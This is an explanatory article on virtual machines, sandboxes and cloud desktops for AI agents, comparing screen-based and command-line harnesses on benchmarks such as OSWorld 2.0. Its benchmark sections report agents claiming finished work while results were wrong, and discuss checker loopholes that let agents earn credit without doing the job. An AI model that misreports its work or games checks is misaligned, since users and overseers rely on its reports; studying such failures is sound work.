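# Giving AI Agents Their Own Computers: Screens, Peripherals, Operating Systems, GPUs and Safety

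## What does it mean to give an AI agent its own computer?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal in repeated steps. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Agents that write programs, fill in forms or run office software need a computer, and companies increasingly supply machines for the agent's use alone. Most of these are virtual machines, which are simulated computers running in a data centre or on somebody's laptop. Few have everything an ordinary office computer has. Many have only a Linux command line, where the agent types a command and gets text back, while others have a Windows desktop with a screen and a mouse.

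Suppose a small company wants an agent to test its new iPhone app, which records voice memos. Apple's development tools run only on a Mac, so the agent needs macOS to build the app. To check that the recording button appears where the designer put it and works, the agent needs a picture of the screen and a way to press the button. Recording needs a microphone, or software that imitates one. The final test, on a real phone, needs a USB cable between the phone and the machine. In a typical Linux sandbox (an environment meant to limit what a program or agent can affect) with only a command line, the agent can only write the app's source code and run tests that don't need Apple's software.

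A milder form of the problem occurs in ordinary web development. The blogger andersonbcdefg, writing when Claude Sonnet 4 was a current model, complained that coding agents could search files, edit them and run tests but could not "close the loop" by opening the finished application and trying it out. In the same post, the blogger partly withdrew the complaint, for a reason that depends on how agents operate computers.

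### The loop and the harness

The model usually runs on its developer's servers, not on the computer it operates. It takes in text and images and puts out text. A separate piece of software, the harness, connects it to the computer.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) sets out one round of the loop for a model that works through a graphical interface, meaning windows, icons and menus. The harness adds a screenshot to the model's input. The model reasons in writing about the current and earlier screenshots and about what it has already done, then names an action, such as a click at a certain point or some text to type. The harness performs the action with a virtual mouse or keyboard and captures the screen again. The rounds continue until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user. (OpenAI trained this model to ask for confirmation before sensitive steps, such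 as entering login details.)

A command-line agent goes through the same rounds with different messages. With Anthropic's code execution tool, a Claude model writes a command and gets back the command's printed output, any error messages and a number that is zero if the command succeeded.

The two kinds of loop overlap more than they seem to. Programs such as xdotool on Linux let a typed command move the mouse or press a key, so andersonbcdefg describes computer use as just alternating between screenshots and shell commands. A coding agent with access to a Mac's command line could therefore already test an application by operating its mouse and keyboard. This is true of machines that have a desktop to screenshot, but many agents' machines don't have one. How much of an agent's work needs a desktop is a separate dispute.

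Because the harness sits between the model and the machine, the two can come from different suppliers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out Windows desktops for agents. Its *Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents FAQs* call this a "bring-your-own-agent model", in which AWS provides the desktop and the connection to it, while the customer provides the agent and pays for the model separately. The agent's computer can also be quite weak, because the heavy calculation happens elsewhere.

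### Four places where an agent can run

An agent's commands usually run in a container, a microVM, a full virtual machine or a physical machine. These differ in how much they share with the host, the computer underneath.

A container is an isolated group of processes that shares its host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. It starts almost instantly and uses little memory. Its weakness is the shared kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on confining agents, says that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. Renting a cloud server does not by itself fix this, because containers inside one virtual machine still share that machine's kernel, as the hosting company Vercel explains. The shared kernel also determines which operating system the agent gets, so a container on a Linux host runs Linux programs. A container can include a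 graphical desktop. Agent Sandbox's *Computer Use* describes one whose desktop the agent's software reaches over the network.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. The hypervisor, a program on the host, creates the machine and supplies its devices, so an agent that gains full control of the guest system still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host. A full virtual machine can have a display, a sound card and USB ports, and it can run Windows as well as Linux. It also uses more memory and takes longer to start than a container. According to a post on the blog of Docker, a company that makes container software, one such machine needs about 4 GB of memory and four processor cores and takes 30 to 60 seconds to boot, while a light container needs roughly 10 MB and starts in less than a second. The user chooses how much memory to assign, so these figures only give an order of magnitude,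 but at these sizes ten agents would need 40 GB in virtual machines and 100 MB in containers.

MicroVMs are virtual machines with a minimal Linux system and very few devices, meant to keep a separate kernel with less overhead. The best known, Firecracker, boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds according to *Tracekit Box*, fast enough to give every job its own machine. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) points out that coding agents often need to build and start containers themselves, and that doing this from inside a container takes elevated privileges that undo much of the isolation. In a microVM, the agent can have a private copy of Docker's software. Docker sells a microVM product and so has an interest in promoting the design, but the technical point holds. The post does not discuss a drawback of the short device list, which makes microVMs fast and hard to attack but is also why they usually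 lack a screen, a sound card or a USB port.

A physical machine that belongs to the agent has no host to share anything with. The blogger andersonbcdefg considered buying Claude a Mac mini, mostly for practical reasons: the files stay where they are, a backup can restore the machine if the agent ruins it, and anyone who wants to watch the agent can plug in a monitor. The blogger conceded that renting makes more sense for anyone who wants to start and stop many agents.

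Many agents have no machine of their own and work directly on their user's computer. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of AI coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited the respondents through a professional network, a Zurich startup community and a university's online channels, and treats the result as anecdotal. The paper also lists 22 sandboxes on the market. Eleven rely on microVMs, and only one, CUA, boots full virtual machines. CUA is also one of the few that the paper describes as made for graphical work. The list leans towards tools for programmers because Prasakis was looking for rivals to a coding sandbox, but it gives a fair idea of the uses sandbox makers have designed for.

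A sandbox is of little use to a programmer unless the agent can reach the project's files, so the user deliberately gives it access to certain folders and web addresses. The University of Cambridge warns its developers in a guide to Docker's sandboxes that each additional folder lets the agent read or change more. Docker has users set these permissions before the agent starts because it believes a model should not decide its own limits.

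### Human parity as a checklist

An agent has human parity on a machine if it can take every action that a person sitting at the machine could take. Here the term refers only to access, so an agent can have human parity without having a person's skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's model had a screen, mouse and keyboard for OSWorld, a set of test tasks on complete operating systems. OpenAI reported that the model completed 38.1% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. Better equipment would not have closed that gap. The voice-memo app shows the reverse problem, since skill cannot make up for a missing cable.

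The table breaks parity down into eleven parts and compares two real products. The code sandbox is the container behind Anthropic's code execution tool, as its documentation described it in November 2026. The cloud desktop is the one that AWS rents out for agents; its entries come from the setup guide, AWS's *Learn more about agents accessing WorkSpaces*, and from the list of tools in AWS's *WorkSpaces Applications MCP server*. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.)

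| Part | What an agent would use it for | Typical code sandbox | Typical cloud desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Checking what a program has drawn | None | Still screenshots, 1280 × 720 pixels |
| Pointer and keyboard | Working programs that accept no typed commands | None | Yes |
| Sound | Listening to a recording, taking part in a call | None | No tool for it |
| Camera | Scanning a code, joining a video meeting | None | No tool for it |
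| Attached devices | Testing on a phone, using a security key | None | No tool for them |
| Choice of operating system | Running software made for one system only | Linux | Windows Server |
| Graphics and compute | 3D work, video editing, training models | One CPU, 5 GiB of memory, no GPU in the specification | Depends on the machine the customer rents |
| Lasting storage | Continuing work from an earlier day | 5 GiB, until the container expires after 30 days | Optional: home folder and settings |
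| Network | Downloading software, using websites | None | Yes, under the customer's rules |
| Accounts | Logging in under an identity of its own | None | Yes, from the company's staff directory |
| Administrator rights | Installing software, changing system settings | No new packages from the internet | Those of the session's user account |

The sandbox fails most of the criteria on the list, but this hardly matters for its purpose, which is to run short programs on files that the user provides. Anthropic preinstalls Python libraries for data analysis and document handling, and blocks internet access for security. After the free monthly allowance, the sandbox costs five cents an hour.

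The cloud desktop comes much closer to the computer a person uses, but AWS gives the agent only ten tools for the mouse, three for the keyboard and one that takes a screenshot. Everything else that a person at a desk might see, hear or plug in is missing. Customers can add their own tools, which run on the desktop itself, so they could probably write one that records a short audio clip. But each call to such a tool must finish within five seconds, so the agent couldn't listen to a whole meeting in one call.

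An agent's desktop may also lack the lasting storage that an employee's has. Microsoft rents out Windows machines in its cloud, called Cloud PCs. A person has their own Cloud PC, which keeps its contents, while an agent takes one from a shared pool and returns it after the task, and the machine resets.

The agent could not test the voice-memo app with either product. It cannot build the app in the sandbox, and although it could click through a Windows program on the AWS desktop, it would have no macOS or phone there.

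### The other "Agent Computer"

The chip maker AMD uses nearly the same words for something else. Its *What are Agent Computers?* describes small physical machines that sit in a home or office, stay on day and night, and need no monitor, keyboard or mouse after setup. The owner sends a message over WhatsApp or Slack, and the agent does the work on the machine and replies the same way. AMD defines the category by hardware for running AI models locally, not by size or constant running. It recommends its own Ryzen AI Max+ processors, with 128 GB of memory shared between the processor and the graphics chip. AMD says this is enough for models of up to 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

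AMD's box exists largely to host the model, whereas a cloud desktop is usually a machine for a remote model to operate. Zettlab, a Chinese startup, goes further with a "three-no" design that has no screen, keyboard or mouse. Its founder argues in DIGITIMES's *A new kind of computer emerges for the age of AI agents* that the user's accumulated data will replace the operating system as the basis of computing. The same article reports that many in the industry doubt the category will reach ordinary consumers. Sellers cite privacy, ownership of one's data and freedom from per-use charges for cloud models, but none of these makes an agent better able to operate a program with a graphical interface.

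One machine can combine the two ideas. AMD's boxes are PCs, some of them with Windows, so an owner can give the agent a desktop on one. Such a box does well on the checklist's compute, storage and administrator rights, and the other items depend on what the owner installs and plugs in. In its small print, AMD advises running an autonomous agent on a separate, clean PC without personal data, or in a virtual machine, and creating dedicated accounts for it.

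The cloud company Fly.io uses the word "computer" more loosely. On its page *Computers for agents*, it tells customers that sandboxes "aren't enough" and offers a "real computer" instead. The product is a Linux machine that keeps its files while it sleeps and resumes where it stopped. This provides one item in the table, lasting storage, which is useful for a coding agent.

### From the first models to the cloud desktops of 2026

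Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced the public beta of computer use on 22 October 2024. Customers supplied the computer that Anthropic's model would operate. The programmer Willison (2024) wrote about this the same day in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, under the heading "You provide the computer", and contrasted it with OpenAI's Code Interpreter, for which OpenAI hosted the machines.

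OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States that worked in a web browser. The blogger andersonbcdefg thought this was far too narrow for real work, which involves saving files, opening them in other programs and moving data between them, and compared it to developing software on a fast-food ordering kiosk. The blogger acknowledged, however, that confining the agent to a browser was good for security.

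In 2026 the large cloud companies began to sell computers for AI agents. They argued that an agent that works the screen can use old software as it is. InfoQ (2026) cites a 2024 Gartner report according to which 75% of organisations run legacy applications that lack modern APIs, the interfaces through which one program can control another. AWS opened a preview of its service on 5 May (*Amazon WorkSpaces now lets AI agents operate desktop applications (Preview)*, 2026). The full release in June added staff-directory identities for agents and a live view from which an operator can cut off an agent in mid-session (AWS, *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents*, 2026). Microsoft released Windows 365 for Agents at almost the same time, with an American preview in May and general availability in the week of 1 June, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Windows 365 for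 Agents*. One preview of the service also included Cloud PCs with Linux, which no supported Microsoft product had offered before.

On 29 September OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents for consumers in ChatGPT. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) both report that Dots have their own cloud computers. Google was by then planning for hundreds of millions of agents, and Venkatapathy and Jnagal (2026), in *Agent Compute Engine deep dive*, explain that it built a new computing service because existing ones could not run that many. Microsoft has been slower to give agents machines they can keep. Its *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026), from 17 November, lists persistent Cloud PCs for agents only as a private preview.

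## Does an agent need a graphical screen, or is a command line enough?

AWS and Microsoft sell desktops for agents because much business software can only be used through a graphical interface. Several research groups think desktops are poorly suited to language models and that an agent should type commands wherever it can. The choice affects what an agent's machine must contain, since using a screen requires a graphical desktop, more memory and a model that can interpret images.

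### Three positions

The case for giving agents a graphical screen is that software companies already build windows and menus for nearly every program they expect people to use, so an agent that can operate these needs no special connection to each program. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, writes that developers do not have to build an API integration for each application with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because the model works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. If this position is right, agents that see only screenshots should do ordinary office work about as well as agents with code tools.

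*CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) proposes replacing that interface with text commands. They argue that a graphical interface reduces a program's state to pixels and relies on pointing and continuous watching, which suit people, while agents work better with named commands and output in a fixed format that shows what changed. Their project adds such commands to programs that lack them. The builder first looks for what lies beneath the graphical interface, such as the file format, the scripting language and the functions that menu items trigger. The builder then writes commands for whatever the program handles, such as tracks in a video editor or pages in a document, along with commands to inspect the project and undo a change. The original program still does the work. For example, the commands for the image editor GIMP start it without its windows, run a script in it and report an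 error if the expected file does not appear.

Yang and colleagues support this by considering how an agent's work is checked. Spreadsheets, diagrams and video timelines are all structured files, so a test program can open them to see whether the agent did its job. If software can check the result by reading the file, they argue, it can often also produce the result by writing the file, without any clicking. This doesn't always follow, since a checker may need only three values from a file that the agent has to write in full. But if the argument is right, text commands should succeed more often and cost less than clicking wherever software can read and write a program's files.

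*CUAWRIGHT* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the harness, which has about 3,000 lines of code and makes every action a terminal command. The model normally gets only the text that the command prints. To look at something, it runs one command to save a screenshot and another to load the picture. It can also move the mouse through xdotool. The machine therefore still has a screen, but the agent looks at it only occasionally.

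*Position: Digital Agents Require Unified Agent-Native Environments* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues for giving agents both a graphical screen and a command line. Its example system, AgentVM, runs on top of an ordinary operating system and gives an agent graphical and text access to the same files and programs. An agent could correct a budget with a script and then look at the resulting chart in the spreadsheet program, without copying files between machines. If the paper is right, agents that can switch between interfaces should do better than agents confined to one, especially on jobs that mix the two.

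### Office work from screenshots alone

The most direct comparison is *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, each with a short brief and some files to edit. A grading program that used no AI then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

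In the browser version of the test, the agents saw screenshots and could click and type. They got no text from inside the documents and no accessibility tree (the structured description of the screen that assistive software uses). Office for the web draws much of its interface as a picture, so the agents could not read a spreadsheet's cells from the page's code either. In the code version, the agents had the same briefs and files but no browser. Their only tools let them run code, view an image and finish the task.

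GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% using only screenshots. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher with code tools. These success rates fit the first position's prediction well.

Using code was also cheaper than using the browser. An attempt by Terra cost $0.17 in the browser and $0.087 with code, and an attempt by Opus cost $2.90 and $0.94. The choice of model affected cost even more. Terra in the browser cost less than a fifth of what Opus cost with code, for nearly the same score. Code tools saved more on 25 longer banking tasks with a median of ten source files each, cutting costs by about 80% for Terra and 90% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. A likely reason, given by Lu and colleagues, is that a harness that attaches a screenshot to every step makes the model's input grow quickly over a long task, and customers pay for that input.

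Most of the remaining errors were reading errors. Terra, Opus and three other models lost no points to clicking, typing or saving, but they sometimes misread a value on the screen. Two tasks that require following a drawn line accounted for all the points Opus lost and more than 80% of those Terra lost. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and didn't mention any limit. Someone who relies on an agent's report would therefore miss most of the misread numbers.

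These tasks are a favourable case for both interfaces, because Excel, Word and PowerPoint are among the world's most familiar programs and standard code libraries can read and write their files.

### Longer work on OSWorld 2.0

The best-known test of longer work is OSWorld 2.0. Its predecessor, OSWorld, is a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, that OpenAI used for its first computer-using model. The original tasks took people a median of about two minutes and agents about 30 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 has since scored 83.5% on a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, above the human score on the original. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) argue in *OSWorld 2.0* that such scores overstate progress because the tasks rarely involve more than one or two programs and end too soon.

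OSWorld 2.0 has 108 workflows. The median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 tool calls per task on average. In one workflow, the agent files an expense claim in an old reimbursement portal. It has to follow a PDF tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts and trace the order through email and bank records. A new email changes the task while the agent is working. The agent must also recover some employee details from an earlier report and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

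To make such tasks repeatable, the team runs its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, because a live website could change its layout or block the agent halfway through a test. Each task starts on a computer that already looks used, with files, messages and account records that agree with each other. If a task is ambiguous, the agent can question a simulated user who knows only certain facts.

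A checker compares the machine's final state with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. The partial score is the share of checkpoint credit the agent earned. A task counts as complete only if the agent met every checkpoint. Most checks are on files and records, but AI judges determine 11.53% of the total score, on questions such as whether an edited image meets the brief.

An agent's partial score can be much higher than its completion rate. Suppose each task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and the agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one. Its expected partial score is 95%, but it would complete only about a quarter of its tasks, because 0.95^27 ≈ 0.25.

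In June 2026, the best agent in XLANG Lab's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8% using batching, which lets a model send several actions in one round. With one action per round, it completed 18.5%. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% but used less than a fifth as many tokens, the units of text by which developers charge.

According to XLANG Lab, the agents forgot constraints in their instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. It attributes the results to these mistakes, not to poor clicking or coding. The agents used under 7% of their budget to find and fix their own mistakes. A person doing the expense claim would keep a list and go back over it, and an agent could do that with either a graphical screen or a command line.

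### The later scores

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so the comparable June figure is 54.8%, not 20.6%. The comparison is still loose because OpenAI used the August version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. On those tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, 2.4 points behind Astra. Astra's advantage in speed was larger. In OpenAI's simulations, it took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

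The website Steel.dev collects published scores and notes how each developer obtained them. The table gives a selection.

| System | Who ran the test | Conditions | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | All 108 tasks, batching | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark | 500 steps, batching | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August version | 66.9% | 32.0% |
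| Simular Sai | Simular, which helped create the benchmark | Its own agent system | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August version, offline subset | 72.6% | None listed |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | August version, offline subset | 70.5% | None listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August version, modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

Simular's agent has a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 but completed fewer tasks, so Astra's 72.6% is not enough to work out its completion rate. Steel.dev calls the 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the best completion rate, although its table lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. The modified grading may explain why. Excluding Fable's result, the best completion rate has risen from about a fifth to about a third since June. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better computer use in November, but Steel.dev lists no OSWorld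 2.0 score for either model.

The completion rate is more useful to an employer when nobody will check the work, because the accounts department may still return an expense claim with 25 of its 27 details right. The partial score is more useful when a person will finish the job.

### When the checker is wrong

A benchmark score also depends on the program that checks the agent's work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models labelled every run, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The reviewers found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the checker rejected a correct solution. In the other seven, the task was broken and no agent could have passed.

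Ten of the 57 runs from OSWorld-Verified (17.5%) had wrong verdicts. One task was to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery, and the result was recorded as the agent's failure.

Errors of this size can change a ranking. Eight of the 57 OSWorld failures, or 14%, were actually successes. At that rate, an agent with a score of 40% would have about eight of its 60 failures per 100 attempts changed to successes, raising its score to 48%. But the sample is small, and Dong and colleagues looked only at failures. Checkers can also pass work that should fail, which inflates scores. The error rate also varied with the type of checker. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 failed runs from WorkArena, a benchmark that checks records in a business system.

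XLANG Lab tried to catch both kinds of error in OSWorld 2.0. Two people solved each task independently, and the team searched for ways to earn credit without doing the job. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the checker tests only the stops along the way, a driving route would pass. The team also looked for loopholes involving files, browser storage and project data, which an agent with a command line can reach directly. A poorly written checker could therefore inflate the scores of text agents more than those of agents that only click.

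### The same tasks from a terminal

Lu and colleagues ran CUAWright on 105 of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks and compared its results with published results for the same models in the standard graphical harness.

| Model | Harness | Partial score | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Graphical | 47.5% | 13.9% | $16.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | CUAWright | 63.2% | 25.7% | $10.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Graphical | 62.7% | 27.3% | $13.90 |
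| GPT-5.6 Sol | CUAWright | 67.9% | 27.6% | $4.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | CUAWright without its file system | 55.5% | 15.5% | $4.90 |

With GPT-5.5, the terminal nearly doubled the completion rate. With the newer Sol, the completion rates differ by 0.3 points, which is less than one task, and the clear gain is lower cost. Part of the saving comes from a price cut in August, but CUAWright would still have cost only $5.70 per task at the old prices. The office tests show the same pattern. As models get better at using a screen, the screen's main disadvantage becomes its cost.

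Without its file system, where the agent keeps notes and small programs it writes and reuses, CUAWright did worse than the graphical harness with the same model. Text commands alone therefore don't explain the advantage. The agent benefits from having somewhere to write things down, which fits XLANG Lab's finding that agents fail by losing track of a long job.

Results on websites support the same conclusion. CUAWright's agent writes code that controls the browser through its debugging connection. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 mostly shorter tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 83.4% to 88.1%. On the 200 long browsing tasks in the Odysseys benchmark, the rate rose from 33.5% to 77.5%, and on the hardest of these it rose from 3.7% to 69.7%.

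WeaveBench comes closer to testing the third position. Each of its 114 tasks requires an agent to both look at a graphical interface and run code. With GPT-5.5, CUAWright passed 53.5% of them, compared with 35.1% for OpenAI's Codex harness. Both agents could use a terminal and a screen, so the difference came from something other than the choice of interface.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does choose between the two. A manager model assigns each subtask either to an agent with a screen or to an agent with a command line. Another model then inspects the machine to check whether the subtask is done, rather than relying on the agent's own report. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, this raised the share of WeaveBench tasks passed from 51.8% to 80.7%, and the completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 from 2.8% to 8.3%. The comparison did not separate the effect of the inspections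 from that of the choice of interface, so the inspections may account for most of the gain. AgentVM's prediction therefore has some indirect support, but none of these experiments compared an agent that had both interfaces with an otherwise identical agent that had only one.

### Good and bad text interfaces

The argument for text commands holds only if the commands are good. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) measures how much this matters by keeping the agent, the tasks and the checker fixed and varying only the release of the program. This works because programs change from release to release while their basic functions stay much the same. The study used 255 tasks in six desktop applications, including the 3D program Blender and the mapping program QGIS. The agents worked through each program's scripting interface and never saw a screen.

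The newest release beat the oldest in all 12 combinations of model and application. In QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33% to 65%. In one task, the agent had to make a map that shades countries by economic output in intervals of fixed width. With the oldest release, it had to build eleven classes by hand through a chain of poorly documented calls, and it failed after 33 rounds and 662,000 input tokens. The newest release had a single operation for this, and the same agent succeeded in 11 rounds with 36,000 tokens.

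Wu and colleagues attribute such differences to whether an agent can find out which operations exist, whether those operations match what users want to achieve, and whether the agent can read back the result. They then wrote a program that generates commands with these three properties and tested it on 368 tasks in eight applications. Agents using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on 72.3% of the tasks with the generated commands, 68.5% with the applications' own scripting interfaces, and 17.4% with CLI-Anything.

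That last figure comes from the makers of a rival system, and CLI-Anything might do better on tasks that its command layers cover. It is still serious evidence against the idea that any layer of commands beats a program's existing interfaces. An agent cannot do a task if the command for it is missing, whereas a menu usually contains everything the program can do. The experiment did not test agents using a screen, so we cannot tell from it whether 17.4% is better or worse than they would score by clicking.

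### Parts and circuits

CUAWright also did well at computer-aided design (CAD), which seems to depend on a screen because engineers turn a part around to look at it from all sides. On BenchCAD, an agent gets four views of a solid part and writes a program that recreates it in three dimensions. The score measures how much the two shapes overlap. GPT-5.5 scored 79.0% in CUAWright, compared with 55.8% in OpenAI's own test with tools. Lu and colleagues used 212 of the 17,900 samples, and OpenAI did not specify which it used. On CADGenBench, where the agent builds mechanical parts from descriptions, the gains were only 2.5 to 3.7 points.

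The agents in these CAD comparisons all wrote code, so the results show that one way of organising a text agent works better than another. They don't show that writing code works better than using a CAD program's graphical interface, which no agent tried. The agents also needed pictures of the original part and of their own attempts, but a program can produce those without a desktop. Newer models have since exceeded the gain from the harness, with OpenAI reporting 95.9% on BenchCAD for GPT-6 Astra.

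In a test of circuit design, by contrast, the agent had to click. Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* reports on 25 tasks in KiCad, a free electronics design program. Practising electrical engineers wrote the tasks to take them no more than about 50 steps, and the agent could use up to 150. It passed four tasks, each of which involved changing a single component in an existing circuit. It passed none of the 16 that required building a circuit from scratch.

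In a typical failed run, the agent spent 30 to 40% of its steps on the interface, opening the program and recovering after entering the wrong editing window. In 72% of the runs, it never drew the necessary wires. Snorkel AI extended two runs to 500 steps, but both still failed. The agent declared itself finished in nine runs, but its work was wrong in five of them. In one, it had typed a resistor's value as "2.80kOhm" where KiCad expects "2.8k". According to Snorkel AI, the agent could have caught such mistakes on the screen or in the text of the netlist, the file that lists a circuit's components and connections.

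This result does not prove that the agent should have edited the circuit's files with text commands, because Snorkel AI did not test that. The 16% pass rate is also a poor guide to current models, since the agent was nearly always Claude Sonnet 4.5, an old model by late 2026. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right control on crowded professional screens, GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. A more lasting concern is that small changes in a program's appearance can disrupt an agent, which Snorkel AI says is why the company Cua AI built the framework behind the test.

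An agent also has to run tests on a circuit design to check it, because some faults can't be found by looking at the screen. *EDA Bench*, a set of 35 tasks in which agents reconstruct circuit boards in KiCad, targets boards that look plausible and open without errors but don't work as intended electrically.

### Work that still requires a screen

Yang and colleagues accept that graphical control is still necessary when a program doesn't expose its state, has no commands that correspond to its functions, can't produce output without its windows, or shows its results only as pixels. Other work done on a screen today doesn't need one.

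Old business programs with no API are the clearest case for a graphical screen. An agent that must enter an order in such a program needs the window, the mouse and the keyboard. How common this need is remains less clear. Gartner's 75% is the share of organisations that have such programs, and an organisation may use them for only a small part of its work.

Testing software that people will use also requires a screen. A command can confirm that a web page contains a button, but a banner may cover the button or the text may run off the edge. The same applies to games and to any interface that changes between screenshots.

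An agent that lays out slides or edits a photograph has to see the result, but it can often do so without a graphical screen. It can work with commands, export an image and look at that, as the CAD agents did. This requires a model that accepts images, but no mouse and perhaps no desktop. The agent needs the program's own window when the exported image differs from what the user will see, or when the edit itself depends on pointing, as in tracing an outline by hand.

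For most other work, a screen is optional. Agents can write software, analyse data and edit ordinary office files from a command line at lower cost, though current models score only a few points lower when they have to use the screen for office files. An unused desktop wastes some memory, and in a harness like CUAWright, screenshots add cost only when the agent takes them. But without a desktop, the agent has to abandon a task if it needs a program that only accepts clicks. For the voice-memo app, the agent needs a command line to write and build the app and a screen to test its recording button.

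## How do the screen, keyboard and mouse reach an agent?

To test the recording button in the voice-memo app, an agent needs to see the screen and press the button, but it doesn't need a real monitor or mouse. The app can draw into memory, the harness can copy the picture from there, and software can generate the click.

### The path of one click

An operating system normally combines the windows of all running programs into one picture and sends it to the monitor. On a machine without a monitor, a virtual display takes its place. The usual one on Linux is Xvfb (X virtual framebuffer), which keeps the picture in ordinary memory. At three bytes per pixel, a 1920 × 1080 picture takes up about 6.2 MB, far less than the desktop and its programs need. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a container with Xvfb, a window manager, a panel and ordinary programs such as Firefox and LibreOffice.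 In a full virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies a simulated display adapter instead.

The harness copies the picture and shrinks it if it is too large for the model. Anthropic's sample code assumes a screen of 1512 × 982 pixels and allows at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million in total. This screen has 1.48 million, so the code multiplies both sides by

√(1,150,000 / (1512 × 982)) ≈ 0.88

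and sends the model an image of 1330 × 864 pixels.

Suppose the centre of the recording button is at (1200, 800), measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screen. In the smaller image it is at about (1056, 704), and a model that finds the button returns those coordinates. The harness divides them by 0.88 and clicks at (1200, 800). If the programmer forgets the division, the click lands at (1056, 704) on the real screen, 144 pixels too far left and 96 too high.

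This kind of mistake is easy to overlook because the error grows with distance from the top-left corner. A click on a menu at (50, 30) would be off by only 6 pixels horizontally and 4 vertically, so early clicks near that corner may work while later ones farther away fail. Orgo, which rents out computers for agents, warns that no error message appears.

Apple's high-resolution Retina screens can cause the opposite error, because a screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction as the mouse's coordinate system. For the same screen, the screenshot would measure 3024 × 1964 pixels and the scale factor would be 0.44. Dividing the model's answer by 0.44 gives (2400, 1600), which is off the screen, so the harness must also halve the result.

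Anthropic's servers also used to cause errors by shrinking oversized images without notifying the harness. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. The current version of the tool rejects oversized images. Newer models also have higher size limits. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts images of up to 3.75 million pixels, enough for a full 1920 × 1080 screen.

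Even with correct scaling, a model can miss a small target. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 × 2160 screen shrinks to about 5 pixels in a 1280 × 720 image. Anthropic's tool therefore has a zoom command that captures part of the screen at full resolution. Keyboard shortcuts avoid the problem. Anthropic also tried cutting screenshots into tiles and drawing a coordinate grid over them, but neither reliably improved accuracy.

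Murdza's *How I taught an AI to use a computer* describes an early open-source agent that used three models: one looked at the screen and chose the next step, another rewrote that step as a command, and a third located the point to click. A single model now does all three jobs. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends having the model write short scripts with PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard, rather than specify clicks one at a time. One script can contain several actions, a loop or a condition.

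### Where the input enters the machine

The harness can inject the click from inside the guest system or through the hypervisor.

A program inside the guest sends input to the operating system, which treats it as if it came from a mouse. On macOS, the user must first give the program two permissions: Screen Recording, to see other programs' windows, and Accessibility, to click and type in them. OpenAI's guide to computer use in Codex, its coding agent, lists both. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, also requests Event Posting.

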